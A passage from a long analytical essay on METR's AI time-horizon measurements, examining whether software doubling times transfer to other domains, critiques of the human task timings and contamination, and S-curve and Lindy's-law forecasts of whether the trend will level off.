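| 28 | 26 h 40 min | 16 min | 6 h 40 min |
| 42 | 106 h 40 min | 1 h 4 min | 13 h 20 min |

Computer use has the same doubling time as software but stays at a hundredth of software's level. Contract law starts at the same level as software but doubles more slowly, so after three and a half years it is at an eighth of software's level. We therefore can't infer a field's rate of improvement from its current level, or the reverse.

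If two horizons grow at the same steady rate, a constant ratio between them is also a constant delay:

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio).

A ratio of 100 is 6.6 doublings, or about 46 months at one doubling every seven months. The claims about rate and lag therefore predict the same thing until software's pace changes. Suppose the doubling time for software drops to three and a half months in month 0, when the horizon for computer use is 1 minute. If computer use speeds up at the same time, its horizon will be 16 minutes after 14 months. If it follows software's path 46 months behind, it will still be doubling every seven months and will have reached only 4 minutes.

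### METR's checks within software

Kwa and colleagues began with nine models released in 2023 and 2024 and tasks that take people at least a minute. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the doubling time was 191 days. But the 2024 models alone gave about three months, so the result depended heavily on which years they used. To extend the series back to 2019, they wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. They wrote these before seeing any AI system attempt them.

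The full series gave 212 days, within about 11% of the result without the short tasks. The two fits share the newer models and the longer tasks, so they were likely to agree to some extent. The check shows that the short tasks did not create the trend, but it provides no evidence about work outside software.

Kwa and colleagues also ran a check that bears more closely on transfer. They scored their longer tasks for messiness, giving one point for each of 16 properties that make real work messier than a test, such as a limited resource, a novel situation or a need to coordinate with others in real time. Models did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict, and success was about eight percentage points lower for each extra point. But they improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the collection. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in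 both halves.

That is evidence for the rate claim and against the level claim, but only over a narrow range of messiness. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Equal gains in percentage points also don't guarantee equal growth in horizons. If success rises from 40% to 80% on tidy tasks and from 10% to 50% on messy ones, then on METR's logistic curve with a β of 1, the horizon grows sixfold on the tidy tasks and ninefold on the messy ones. Kwa and colleagues said they had designed these checks to detect large differences in trend, and the checks could easily have missed a difference of this size.

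Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from large open-source projects. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They doubted that this showed faster progress on more realistic work, because the people who estimated task lengths for SWE-bench had underestimated the easiest tasks, which makes the weaker models' horizons too short and so exaggerates the growth.

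An error like that can easily account for the difference. A 104-day doubling time means 3.5 doublings a year. If the estimates are a third of the true times for the easiest tasks and correct for the hardest, the error adds log₂(3), or 1.6, doublings to that year's apparent growth, which shortens the doubling time to 72 days. Comparing rates between domains therefore requires task times that are equally accurate for short and long tasks, which few collections have.

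Finally, METR tried three models on five problems from its own code. Contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix these as the staff who maintained the code, and the models did about as well as METR's curves predicted when the contractors' times were used as the task length. The time horizon therefore reflects how long tasks take a capable newcomer. If the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times stays constant and the horizon doubles every seven months, models would reach a given horizon in maintainers' hours 16 to 29 months later than in contractors' hours.

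### Horizons in other domains

Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR applied the method to other domains in July 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the work found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

In a January 2026 note for METR about the limits of the measure, Kwa wrote that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. In visual computer use, where a system works from images of a screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

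These results show that horizons differ in level across kinds of work, and METR never claimed otherwise. They give some support to the claim about rate, although "similar exponential trends" is looser than "equal doubling times". METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time for software at 196 days. If the computer-use horizon grew at that rate, a 40- to 100-fold gap would amount to a lag of about three to three and a half years. If it grew at half that rate, the gap would keep widening, so there would be no fixed lag.

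A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems, so the measure may not apply at all to some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that Kwa and Cheng found only a weak connection between task length and difficulty when models had to answer questions about videos. Some software work has the same problem. OpenAI built a test from paid freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why.

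### Why ten-minute tasks still need people

The best models of early 2025 had not taken over writing emails, which usually takes minutes, even if they could do hour-long tasks. Epoch AI gave three reasons for this.

AI systems' time horizons depend on the domain. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and typically needed under two minutes, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. In chess, by contrast, programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, by a rough conversion from chess ratings to thinking time, but that would have been a poor basis for forecasting the automation of office work.

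Another is reliability. On a logistic curve with a β of 1, the horizon is inversely proportional to the odds of success that a user requires. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, so a one-hour horizon becomes 15 minutes. Raising it from 50% to 99% multiplies the odds by 99, which leaves about 36 seconds. Epoch AI was cautious about the 99% figure. Kwa's note says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them.

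Requiring a higher success rate shortens every horizon but need not slow its growth. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Kwa points out that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a change in how models handle short tasks can move the horizon for long ones.

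Epoch AI's third reason is that real tasks come bundled with other work. A system can't answer an email about a job without knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free, or follow up on a conversation without knowing what people said. METR deliberately leaves this context out of its tasks so that people and models start with the same information. Horizons on self-contained tasks could therefore grow rapidly while the share of real emails that models can handle barely changes, until someone gives them access to calendars and meeting records. This is the most serious of the three reasons for forecasting automation, because access depends on privacy rules and office habits, which may not improve steadily.

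Epoch AI concluded that METR had found evidence of exponential improvement on the kinds of tasks that software tests usually capture, and that the doubling time mattered more than the current horizon.

### Doubts about the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's measurements are too flawed to show even how fast AI is improving at software. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks, and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Witkin thinks this rewarded most of them for working slowly, which would inflate both the task times and the models' time horizons.

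The effect of the pay is less clear than he suggests. Epoch AI thought the same study's pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to better-paid tasks. METR also calculated task times from successful attempts only. Kwa notes that the estimates would have been higher if METR had treated a failure after several hours as a sign that the task takes longer than that.

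A common answer to Witkin is that only the trend matters, because if every task time is too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. He replies that the error probably varies with task length. A specialist may be no faster than a generalist on a one-minute task but many times faster on a long one. Correcting for this would reduce the times for long tasks more than those for short ones, so growth would look slower.

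He is right that this could happen, but the possible effect is limited. METR's longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. If specialists did the longest tasks 18 times faster and the shortest no faster, with the speedup growing steadily in between, that range would shrink to 9.1 doublings. The doubling time would rise from seven months to about ten, a meaningful slowdown, but growth would still be exponential.

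Some of his own evidence also suggests the opposite. He cites METR's finding that people spent between 25% and 75% of their time on tasks of five to 15 minutes reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead takes up a much larger share of short tasks than of long ones, so subtracting it would widen the apparent range of task times and shorten the doubling time.

His criticism is stronger for recent years, where the result depends on a few long tasks. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have estimated times instead of measured ones, so METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. An error in those times affects the estimated growth for one year far more than the average since 2019.

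### Tasks that developers can train for

By one count, only 14 tasks in the original collection took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' time horizons fell for much of 2025. Descriptions of these tasks were public, so a developer could buy or generate similar problems for training, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon. A developer might do this without intending to game the test, because it wants to sell models that are good at cybersecurity and machine learning.

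Witkin adds that the answers to about a third of the tasks in METR's main source were public. He matched 35 of the task families METR used to a list of contamination risks, meaning risks that models had seen the tasks in training. He found 11 families with public solutions and ten more in which the tasks themselves were public, and concludes that nearly two thirds of the tasks pose some risk of contamination. Those 21 families are 60% of the ones he could match, and families differ in size, so the share of tasks is uncertain, but it is still large enough to make any single model's score doubtful.

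The argument is weaker against the long-run trend, because a handful of tasks can't explain six years of growth, and METR has since enlarged the collection to 228. But it is stronger against transfer to other work than its proponents usually make it. Any task that a program can score can also serve as a training exercise, as Kwa acknowledges, and developers train heavily on such exercises. Growth may be fast in software partly because a program can check the answers easily. A domain where an expert has to read every answer might grow more slowly even if models have no particular weakness in it.

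METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their software work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests. This evidence is about the level of performance, so it can't show whether performance judged this way is improving more slowly.

In the comments on Witkin's article at Transformer, a reader cited METR's cross-domain results against critics who had expected the trend to stop at software. Witkin answered that many of the other tests rely on guessed task times and use similarly unrealistic tasks, and that developers also target them in training. Those tests therefore add little independent support.

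He then said that the right update from METR's graph is zero. That would be true only if the graph's result were equally probable whether or not capabilities are growing exponentially, meaning a likelihood ratio of 1. His objections show that the ratio may be close to 1, especially for claims about work in general, but not that it is exactly 1. In the same discussion, he accepted that the graph is decent evidence of some improvement in software.

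### When longer tasks are hardly harder

The broadest test so far outside software is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), by a group at MIT. The group started from the US Department of Labor's list of tasks that make up American jobs, and collected more than 60,000 ratings of work by 41 language models on over 6,000 kinds of task. Raters with experience of the job estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether a manager would accept the model's answer without edits.

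In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Making a task ten times longer cut a 50% chance of success to about 43%, compared with about 9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in METR's data. In roughly half of the job families, the survey detected no effect of length, so a time horizon would be meaningless for those jobs.

They nevertheless calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, much shorter than METR's seven. It would be easy to conclude that AI is improving faster at ordinary jobs than at software. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to 70% in five quarters. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), that is a gain of 0.44. The number of doublings follows from

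doublings = gain in log-odds / log-odds lost each time the task length doubles.

In this survey, doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.08, so the ten-point improvement over 15 months, a gain of 0.44, equals about 5.4 doublings, or one every 2.8 months. If β were 1, as in METR's data, each doubling would lower the log-odds by 0.69, and the same improvement would equal 0.64 doublings, or one every 23 months.

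So the doubling time depends on how steeply success falls with length as well as on how fast models improve. Users may notice very different rates of improvement in two domains with equal doubling times. For domains with such flat curves, the success rate is the better measure. Mertens and colleagues found it rising by eight to ten percentage points a year, and expect it to reach 88% to 97% by 2030 if that pace lasts, which they regard as an upper bound.

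The method Mertens and colleagues used may partly explain the flatness. Raters' guesses about length are noisier than METR's timings, and that noise flattens a curve. The models only had to produce text, so they had fewer chances to go wrong partway through a long job than an agent working on a computer. The researchers also used GPT-4 to pick tasks on which a language model would save at least 10% of a person's time, which excluded work that models could not help with. But the differences between job families are harder to explain by the method, and they are evidence against applying one domain's curve to another.

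### Equal multiples, unequal gains

Nguyen and Fithian found a similar problem inside METR's own data. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using item-response theory, a set of methods that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them at the same time. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with

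log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t),

where α is the system's ability, t is the human time for the task and f is a curve that the data can bend, as long as it never slopes downwards. A straight line for f gives back METR's assumption.

The fitted curve was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI systems, though their lengths differed by up to a factor of 15. So going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

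Suppose that the first of those steps takes one unit of ability, the second takes four, and ability rises by one unit every six months. The horizon grows tenfold in the first six months, doubling every 1.8 months, and then takes two years to grow tenfold again, doubling every 7.2 months. Someone who extrapolated from the first six months would expect far too much growth. Seeing the doubling time lengthen would lead an observer to think progress had slowed, although ability rose at the same pace throughout.

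To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to some families of tasks and predicted results on the others. Both curves predicted better than the straight line on all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the curves nearly coincide with the straight line, so the finding changes the latest horizon estimates little.

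They don't dispute the exponential growth. Their statistical models don't use release dates, so they observe the trend over time in the results. When they plotted ability itself, rescaled to match METR's units, they got almost exactly METR's published horizons. So even where METR's straight line was a poor measure of time, it may have been a good measure of ability.

Nobody knows the shape of f for other domains, or for software tasks longer than a day. In another domain, f could be flat where it is steep for software. Two horizons can therefore grow at the same rate while the underlying abilities grow at different rates, or the reverse. Even within a domain, task length leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

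### How both sides move the claim

Proponents widen the claim when they extend it from software tasks to "capabilities". METR has encouraged this with its summary of the 2025 study, which Witkin quotes. The summary begins by proposing a measure of "AI performance" and mentions software only at the end. Kwa and colleagues wrote that a system with a one-month horizon on software might be capable in many other ways, because past abilities had tended to rise together. That is a reason for the wider claim, but they did not say how closely other domains would have to follow software.

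Sceptics do the opposite when they switch from software to whichever domain is furthest behind. AI's poor performance at making coffee or using a computer is a fair objection to the claim that AI can do any task a person can do in an hour, but it doesn't count against a claim about how fast AI is improving until someone has measured that performance at least twice.

The two sides could agree beforehand on a domain where software's lead was large. Ana might claim that on a private set of visual computer-use tasks, each timed with at least three experienced people, the best public model's 50% horizon will double every 196 days from January 2027 to January 2029. That is a thirteenfold increase, so a horizon that starts at 10 minutes would reach 2 hours 13 minutes. She allows a factor of two either way, so a result below 1 hour 6 minutes or above 4 hours 25 minutes would prove her wrong. At half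 the rate, the horizon would reach only 36 minutes. Her claim also fails if longer tasks turn out to be no harder for the models, because there would then be no horizon to measure. If the result is close to 2 hours, Ben has to accept that software's rate carried over to computer use, even if the same model still can't do physical tasks such as making coffee.

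## Exponential growth or levelling off

Ana's forecast for computer use assumes two years of steady doubling. Critics of such forecasts often reply that every exponential eventually levels off into an S-curve. They are right that nothing doubles forever, but their reply leaves open when growth will slow, and the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about that.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

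The standard S-curve is the logistic function. For a time horizon h that grows towards a ceiling K, it is

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where r sets the speed of growth and m is the date of the inflection point, the point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. At t = m the exponent is zero, so h equals K/2. The ceiling is therefore always twice the value at the inflection point.

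Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the formula becomes

h(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − m)),

which is plain exponential growth. The S-curve falls short of this exponential by exactly the fraction h/K. At 1% of its ceiling it is 1% too low, and at half its ceiling it is at half the exponential's value.

Suppose that a horizon of about an hour is doubling every seven months, and compare three possible futures.

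| Months from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.99 hours |
| 23 | 10 hours | 9.9 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 47 | 100 hours | 91 hours | 50 hours |
| 70 | 1,000 hours | 500 hours | 91 hours |

After nearly two years, the lowest and highest curves are only 9% apart. METR's measurements are much less precise than that. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for example, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Averaging over many models helps, but it would still be very hard to tell the curves apart from their first 23 months alone.

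"It will level off some day" and "it has not levelled off yet" are therefore both compatible with all the data so far. Both claims would also be compatible with growth that stops next year or in 2040.

The ceiling matters much less for short forecasts. If a horizon has reached a tenth of its ceiling, on a curve that began by doubling every seven months, it grows by a factor of 1.68 over the next six months, compared with 1.81 if the original exponential rate continued. Over five years it grows by a factor of 9.8, compared with 380 at the original rate. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected performance only six months ahead, and only on the condition that the trend seemed to be holding.

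An online analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's results, including steady growth, accelerating growth and an S-curve. It found that the data barely favoured any of them, so a long-range forecast depends mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Its S-curve puts the ceiling on ability, which behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon, rather than on the horizon itself. Anyone who claims that growth has passed its inflection point needs to specify the scale, because the implied ceiling depends on it. An S-curve in minutes with its inflection point at one hour has a ceiling of two hours. If the S-curve is in the logarithm, starts at one second and has its midpoint at one hour, the ceiling is 3,600 hours, or nearly two working years.

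### Ge, Bastani and Bastani's S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons. They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. Kwa and colleagues had also considered an S-curve, but theirs had its inflection point far in the future.

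Ge and colleagues had a reason to expect slower growth. They thought that the base abilities of language models had improved exponentially until larger training runs became too expensive, and that reasoning had then kept overall progress going. New technologies often improve fastest when they first appear, so the gains from reasoning might soon run out as well. Their second model describes this as

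h = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t)),

where b(t) is base ability, r(t) is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both abilities follow logistic curves, and r counts as zero for a model without reasoning. They multiplied the two parts because they thought that reasoning needs a good base model to work on.

In this version, the same data gave an inflection point for base ability that had already passed, on 21 November 2024, and one for reasoning that was still to come, on 6 June 2026. The single curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that data alone could not rule out either exponential growth or a plateau.

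### What a product of S-curves looks like

They also proved a theorem about what happens when several technologies improve in turn. Suppose that k technologies each follow a logistic curve, with their inflection points evenly spaced, and that overall ability is the product of all k. Before the first inflection point, every part grows exponentially and so does the product. After the last, the product levels off. In between, it is roughly

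f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²),

where x is time and α is the gap between inflection points. Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential progress until the final inflection point, but with a rate that declines along the way.

The decline is large. If three equally fast technologies together double ability every seven months, then two of them double it every ten and a half months, and the last one alone doubles it every 21 months. On a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the product bends downwards throughout. It can look straight over a short stretch, especially in noisy data, but someone with precise data over a longer stretch should see it slowing well before it stops.

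METR's data, by contrast, show growth speeding up. In its January 2026 update, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A product of logistic curves can never speed up like this, because each part's percentage growth rate only falls. The fitted model can, because the 1 in its formula keeps the bracket at 1, adding no growth, until reasoning arrives and the bracket starts to rise. The theorem therefore supports the idea that several short-lived advances can add up to a long run of growth, but it does not describe the acceleration that the fitted model was supposed to explain.

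The idea is also compatible with continued exponential growth. Transistor density rose in waves for decades, and its average growth over several waves looked much like an exponential. If a new technology arrives whenever an old one levels off, and adds about as much, the overall trend can continue. Ge and colleagues accept this and say the question is then whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, which they leave to people who know the field.

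### Errors in minutes and errors in ratios

To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues calculated each one's mean squared error in minutes. The square root of that error shows roughly how far a curve typically misses.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss | What the fitting procedure optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes | Squared error in minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes | Likelihood of passes and failures on the tasks |
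| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes | Squared error in the logarithm of minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes | Likelihood of passes and failures on the tasks |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes | Likelihood of passes and failures on the tasks |

The single S-curve seems to fit much better, but it is the only curve that was fitted to minimise the error shown in the table. METR's exponential was fitted to minimise proportional error.

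GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, and the original GPT-4 had one of 5.4 minutes. Suppose a curve is 10% too high for the newer model and gives GPT-4 half its true horizon. In minutes, the misses are 17.3 and 2.7, so after squaring, the newer model's miss counts about 40 times as much. In logarithms, GPT-4's miss counts about 50 times as much as the newer model's after squaring. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and it can be badly wrong about the first five years while adding very little to the total squared error.

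Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty is also multiplicative. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to a little over twice it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also takes logarithms of METR's horizons, because doing so puts progress on a roughly linear scale.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. An exponential has two parameters, a single S-curve has three, and the two-part model has six for its growth curves, which is a lot for 15 models.

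### What METR measured next

An S-curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes. The fitted curve may not pass exactly through that point, but it typically misses the data by only five minutes, so its ceiling should be close to this.

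METR had already published a higher figure in its table of 29 January 2026, a week before the date on the preprint. The table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks and 320 minutes on the enlarged collection. By itself, this was weak evidence against the fit, because the confidence interval on the original tasks started at 110 minutes.

The next results were much harder to reconcile with the implied ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, three and a half times the ceiling. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported at least 16 hours, more than four and a half times the ceiling. The change of tasks can't explain the gap. The largest increase it caused in any model's horizon was 55%, for GPT-5, and dividing 12 hours by 1.55 still leaves almost eight.

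These results refute the single S-curve with an inflection point in June 2025, but not an S-curve with a higher ceiling, since a horizon of 16 hours is equally compatible with a ceiling of 100 hours or 1,000.

They also count against a steady doubling every seven months. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 would have grown to a little over three hours a year later, about a quarter of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The 89-day doubling time would have given about 17 hours. Citing Opus 4.6 as a success for METR's original trend means replacing that trend's rate with a faster one.

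The two-part model also did badly, because its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. On that exponential, the horizon would have been about four and a half to five hours at the reasoning inflection point in June. Reasoning would then have had half its rise left, so if base ability had little left to gain, the overall ceiling would have been roughly ten hours. This estimate is cruder than the one for the single curve, but 16 hours is well above it.

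Its more interesting prediction was that growth would slow after the middle of 2026. METR's series can't test that because, as Nguyen and Fithian write, it ended with Claude Mythos in May. If growth has levelled off since then, at a much higher level than the model expected, the series would not show it.

How badly this reflects on Ge and colleagues depends on which of their claims is being judged. They wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast", that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They did show this, partly because their own forecast was also fragile. But they also made the much stronger claim that the data did "not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons". For the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, they kept the disclaimer but changed the title to a firmer one, *Position*,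 with a subtitle stating that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

### Alexander's argument from failed forecasts

Scott Alexander used the fit as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), whose title refers to S-curves. He grants that every exponential levels off eventually, but says this gives no information about when, and that people who guess the date from the shape of a curve often guess too early.

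He says the best remedy is to understand the process. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, how often people recover and how many can still catch it can forecast when cases will peak. Someone without this kind of knowledge should fall back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. AI has been improving quickly since about 2019, so by this rule the trend should continue for about another seven years. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to stop short of some frightening level must either offer a model of the process or explain why they reject Lindy's law as the default.

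Besides the fit by Ge and colleagues, he gives two examples of levelling off forecast too early. The United Nations kept predicting that countries' falling birth rates would flatten out, but they kept falling at the same pace. The International Energy Agency kept forecasting in its yearly report, the *World Energy Outlook*, that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing.

Neither example is a clean test, though both are striking. The agency bases its main projections on policies that governments have adopted or announced, and does not present the projections as predictions. The UN was right that birth rates have to stop falling at some point, and Alexander himself says this may have happened in South Korea in 2025.

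He gives the airspeed record as an example of growth that did stop. Turbojets replaced propellers, and faster engines replaced turbojets. Each type improved until it approached its limits. The last type reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. He thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted this.

Lindy's law would not have predicted that aircraft speeds would level off. The speed record for crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane reached 3,530 kilometres an hour. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, so a forecaster in 1976 using the formula behind Alexander's figure for AI would have given the trend a 97% chance of lasting at least two more years. One outcome that had a 3% chance under the rule doesn't refute it, but the example gives more support to Alexander's advice to study the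 process than to his fallback, Lindy's law.

Moore's 1975 forecast that growth in components per chip would slow is another case where studying the process worked. The slowdown came a few years sooner than he expected, so forecasters who look for a source of growth that is about to run out aren't always pessimistic too early.

### Where the 22% comes from

Alexander gives the AI trend a 22% chance of ending within two years. To get this figure, suppose that someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction u of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend is a years old, its total life is a/u. It will last at least s more years if a/u is greater than a + s, which means that u is less than a/(a + s). So

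P(at least s more years) = a / (a + s).

With a = 7 and s = 2, the probability is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend ends sooner. Setting s equal to a gives 50%, so the trend's median remaining life equals its current age.

He illustrates this with a geyser. If it last erupted ten minutes ago and we know nothing else, the formula gives an 86% chance that it will erupt within the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in a billion.

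Alexander also says that a process will continue "on average" as long as it has already, and this is a different claim. Under the formula above, the average remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last so long that they swamp the rest. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns how long signs of alien technology might last, states the law in terms of the average and derives a steeper curve from it. If the average remaining life equals the age, then

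P(at least s more years) = (a / (a + s))².

For AI that is 60%, and the chance of an end within two years rises from 22% to 40%. Alexander specified his version, a Pareto distribution whose median matches the age, though he also asked "what does this even mean in the case of AI?"

### When the clock starts

The start date matters at least as much as the formula.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of two more years if the median remaining life equals the age | Chance if the average does |
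|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | About 70 years | 97% | 95% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 89% | 79% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 years | 82% | 67% |
| Alexander's "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 78% | 60% |
| Faster growth and reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 25% |

Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he counts from 2017 or 2010 to estimate when a discovery as important as transformers or deep learning will arrive. The median waits are nine and sixteen years. The formula reaches 25% at a third of the age, so he gives a 25% chance of such a discovery within three to five years. Those dates suit that question, but they show how easily one can assign several ages to the same field.

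His wording best fits the last row of the table. He says that the median time until a mysterious trend "changes shape" should equal the time since its last change. METR's doubling time has been much shorter since 2024 than over the full period, so the last change was about two years ago, and his rule gives a 50% chance of another within the next two years. But that change could be another speed-up, so the rule doesn't imply a 50% chance of levelling off.

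### Which trends to compare, and who picked them

Lindy's law describes things that do not wear out, such as books and ideas. A book that people have read for a century appeals to more than one generation. A person who reaches 100 has shown good health, but nobody expects them to live to 200. A forecaster has to decide whether a trend is more like the book or the person.

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises similar questions about bathing machines, the roofed carts in which people were once wheeled to the sea. What exactly are we measuring the age of, how much more life should we expect for each year of age, and how often should we update? The essay treats these as problems of turning a loose claim into a precise prediction. A further problem is that a forecaster who applies the Lindy effect every year will predict the longest remaining life just before the thing disappears.

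An exponential trend that depends on growing inputs looks more like something that wears out. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, by the estimate Ord cites, and seven more years at that rate would multiply it by about 16,000. If horizons kept doubling every seven months over the same period, they would grow from 16 hours to about 65,000, which is more than 30 years of one person's work. Better algorithms may replace some of the computing power, and such horizons may be possible. But Lindy's law is justified by total ignorance, and someone who knows these numbers is no longer totally ignorant. Alexander makes the same point, and reports that forecasters who study the inputs expect the current pace to be sustainable for a few more years. Their estimate deserves more weight than the 22%.

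The assumption that we are looking at the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People started arguing about METR's chart because horizons had become impressive, and a trend usually attracts more attention as it gets older. If the chance that someone looks at a trend rises in proportion to how much of its life has passed, the probability that a seven-year-old trend lasts to nine years falls to (7/9)², or 60%. The version of Lindy's law based on the average happens to give the same figure.

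Hindsight also affects the choice of examples. Alexander's are famous because growth continued after experts expected it to slow. Correct forecasts of levelling off make dull charts that few people share. Someone could also collect many cases where growth fell short of a forecast. Kurzweil, for example, predicted that growth would keep speeding up, and his forecast for the $1,000 brain missed by a factor of about 470.

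Even so, the examples show that expecting the next year to resemble the last is a good habit. Suppose a trend lasts ten years, and each year one forecaster says it will stop within the year and another says it won't. The second forecaster is right nine times out of ten. But the habit doesn't help much in judging whether a trend will last a decade, and one miss at the end may cost an investor more than nine small successes earned.

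### Who has to explain what

Alexander is right about people who say that AI will level off below a particular level. They have made a forecast, and "all exponentials end" is no support for it, because it would be equally true if AI levelled off far above that level. But the same standard applies to someone who says that AI will reach the level by a given date. (Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, so he has an interest in the answer.)

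A sceptic who claims only that the data can't settle whether growth is exponential or levelling off doesn't have to say where or when it will level off. Ge and colleagues took roughly this position in their disclaimer, and the data support them on that point. Only their stronger statements needed a better argument.

The default doesn't give proponents much certainty either. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one working month takes about 3.4 doublings, or two years at one doubling every seven months. Alexander's figures imply a 78% chance that the trend lasts that long. Someone could reasonably plan for the trend to continue, but the roughly one in five chance that it ends sooner is too large to ignore.

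Sceptics can meet his demand for a model. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies will no longer be able to scale it up cheaply. That forecast includes a cause, a rough date and an old rate to compare with. Starting from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, horizons would reach about 48 hours a year later at the old rate and about 160 at the recent rate. To tell which rate held, METR or someone else would need many tasks that take people several days or weeks.

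## What makes a test of a trend fair

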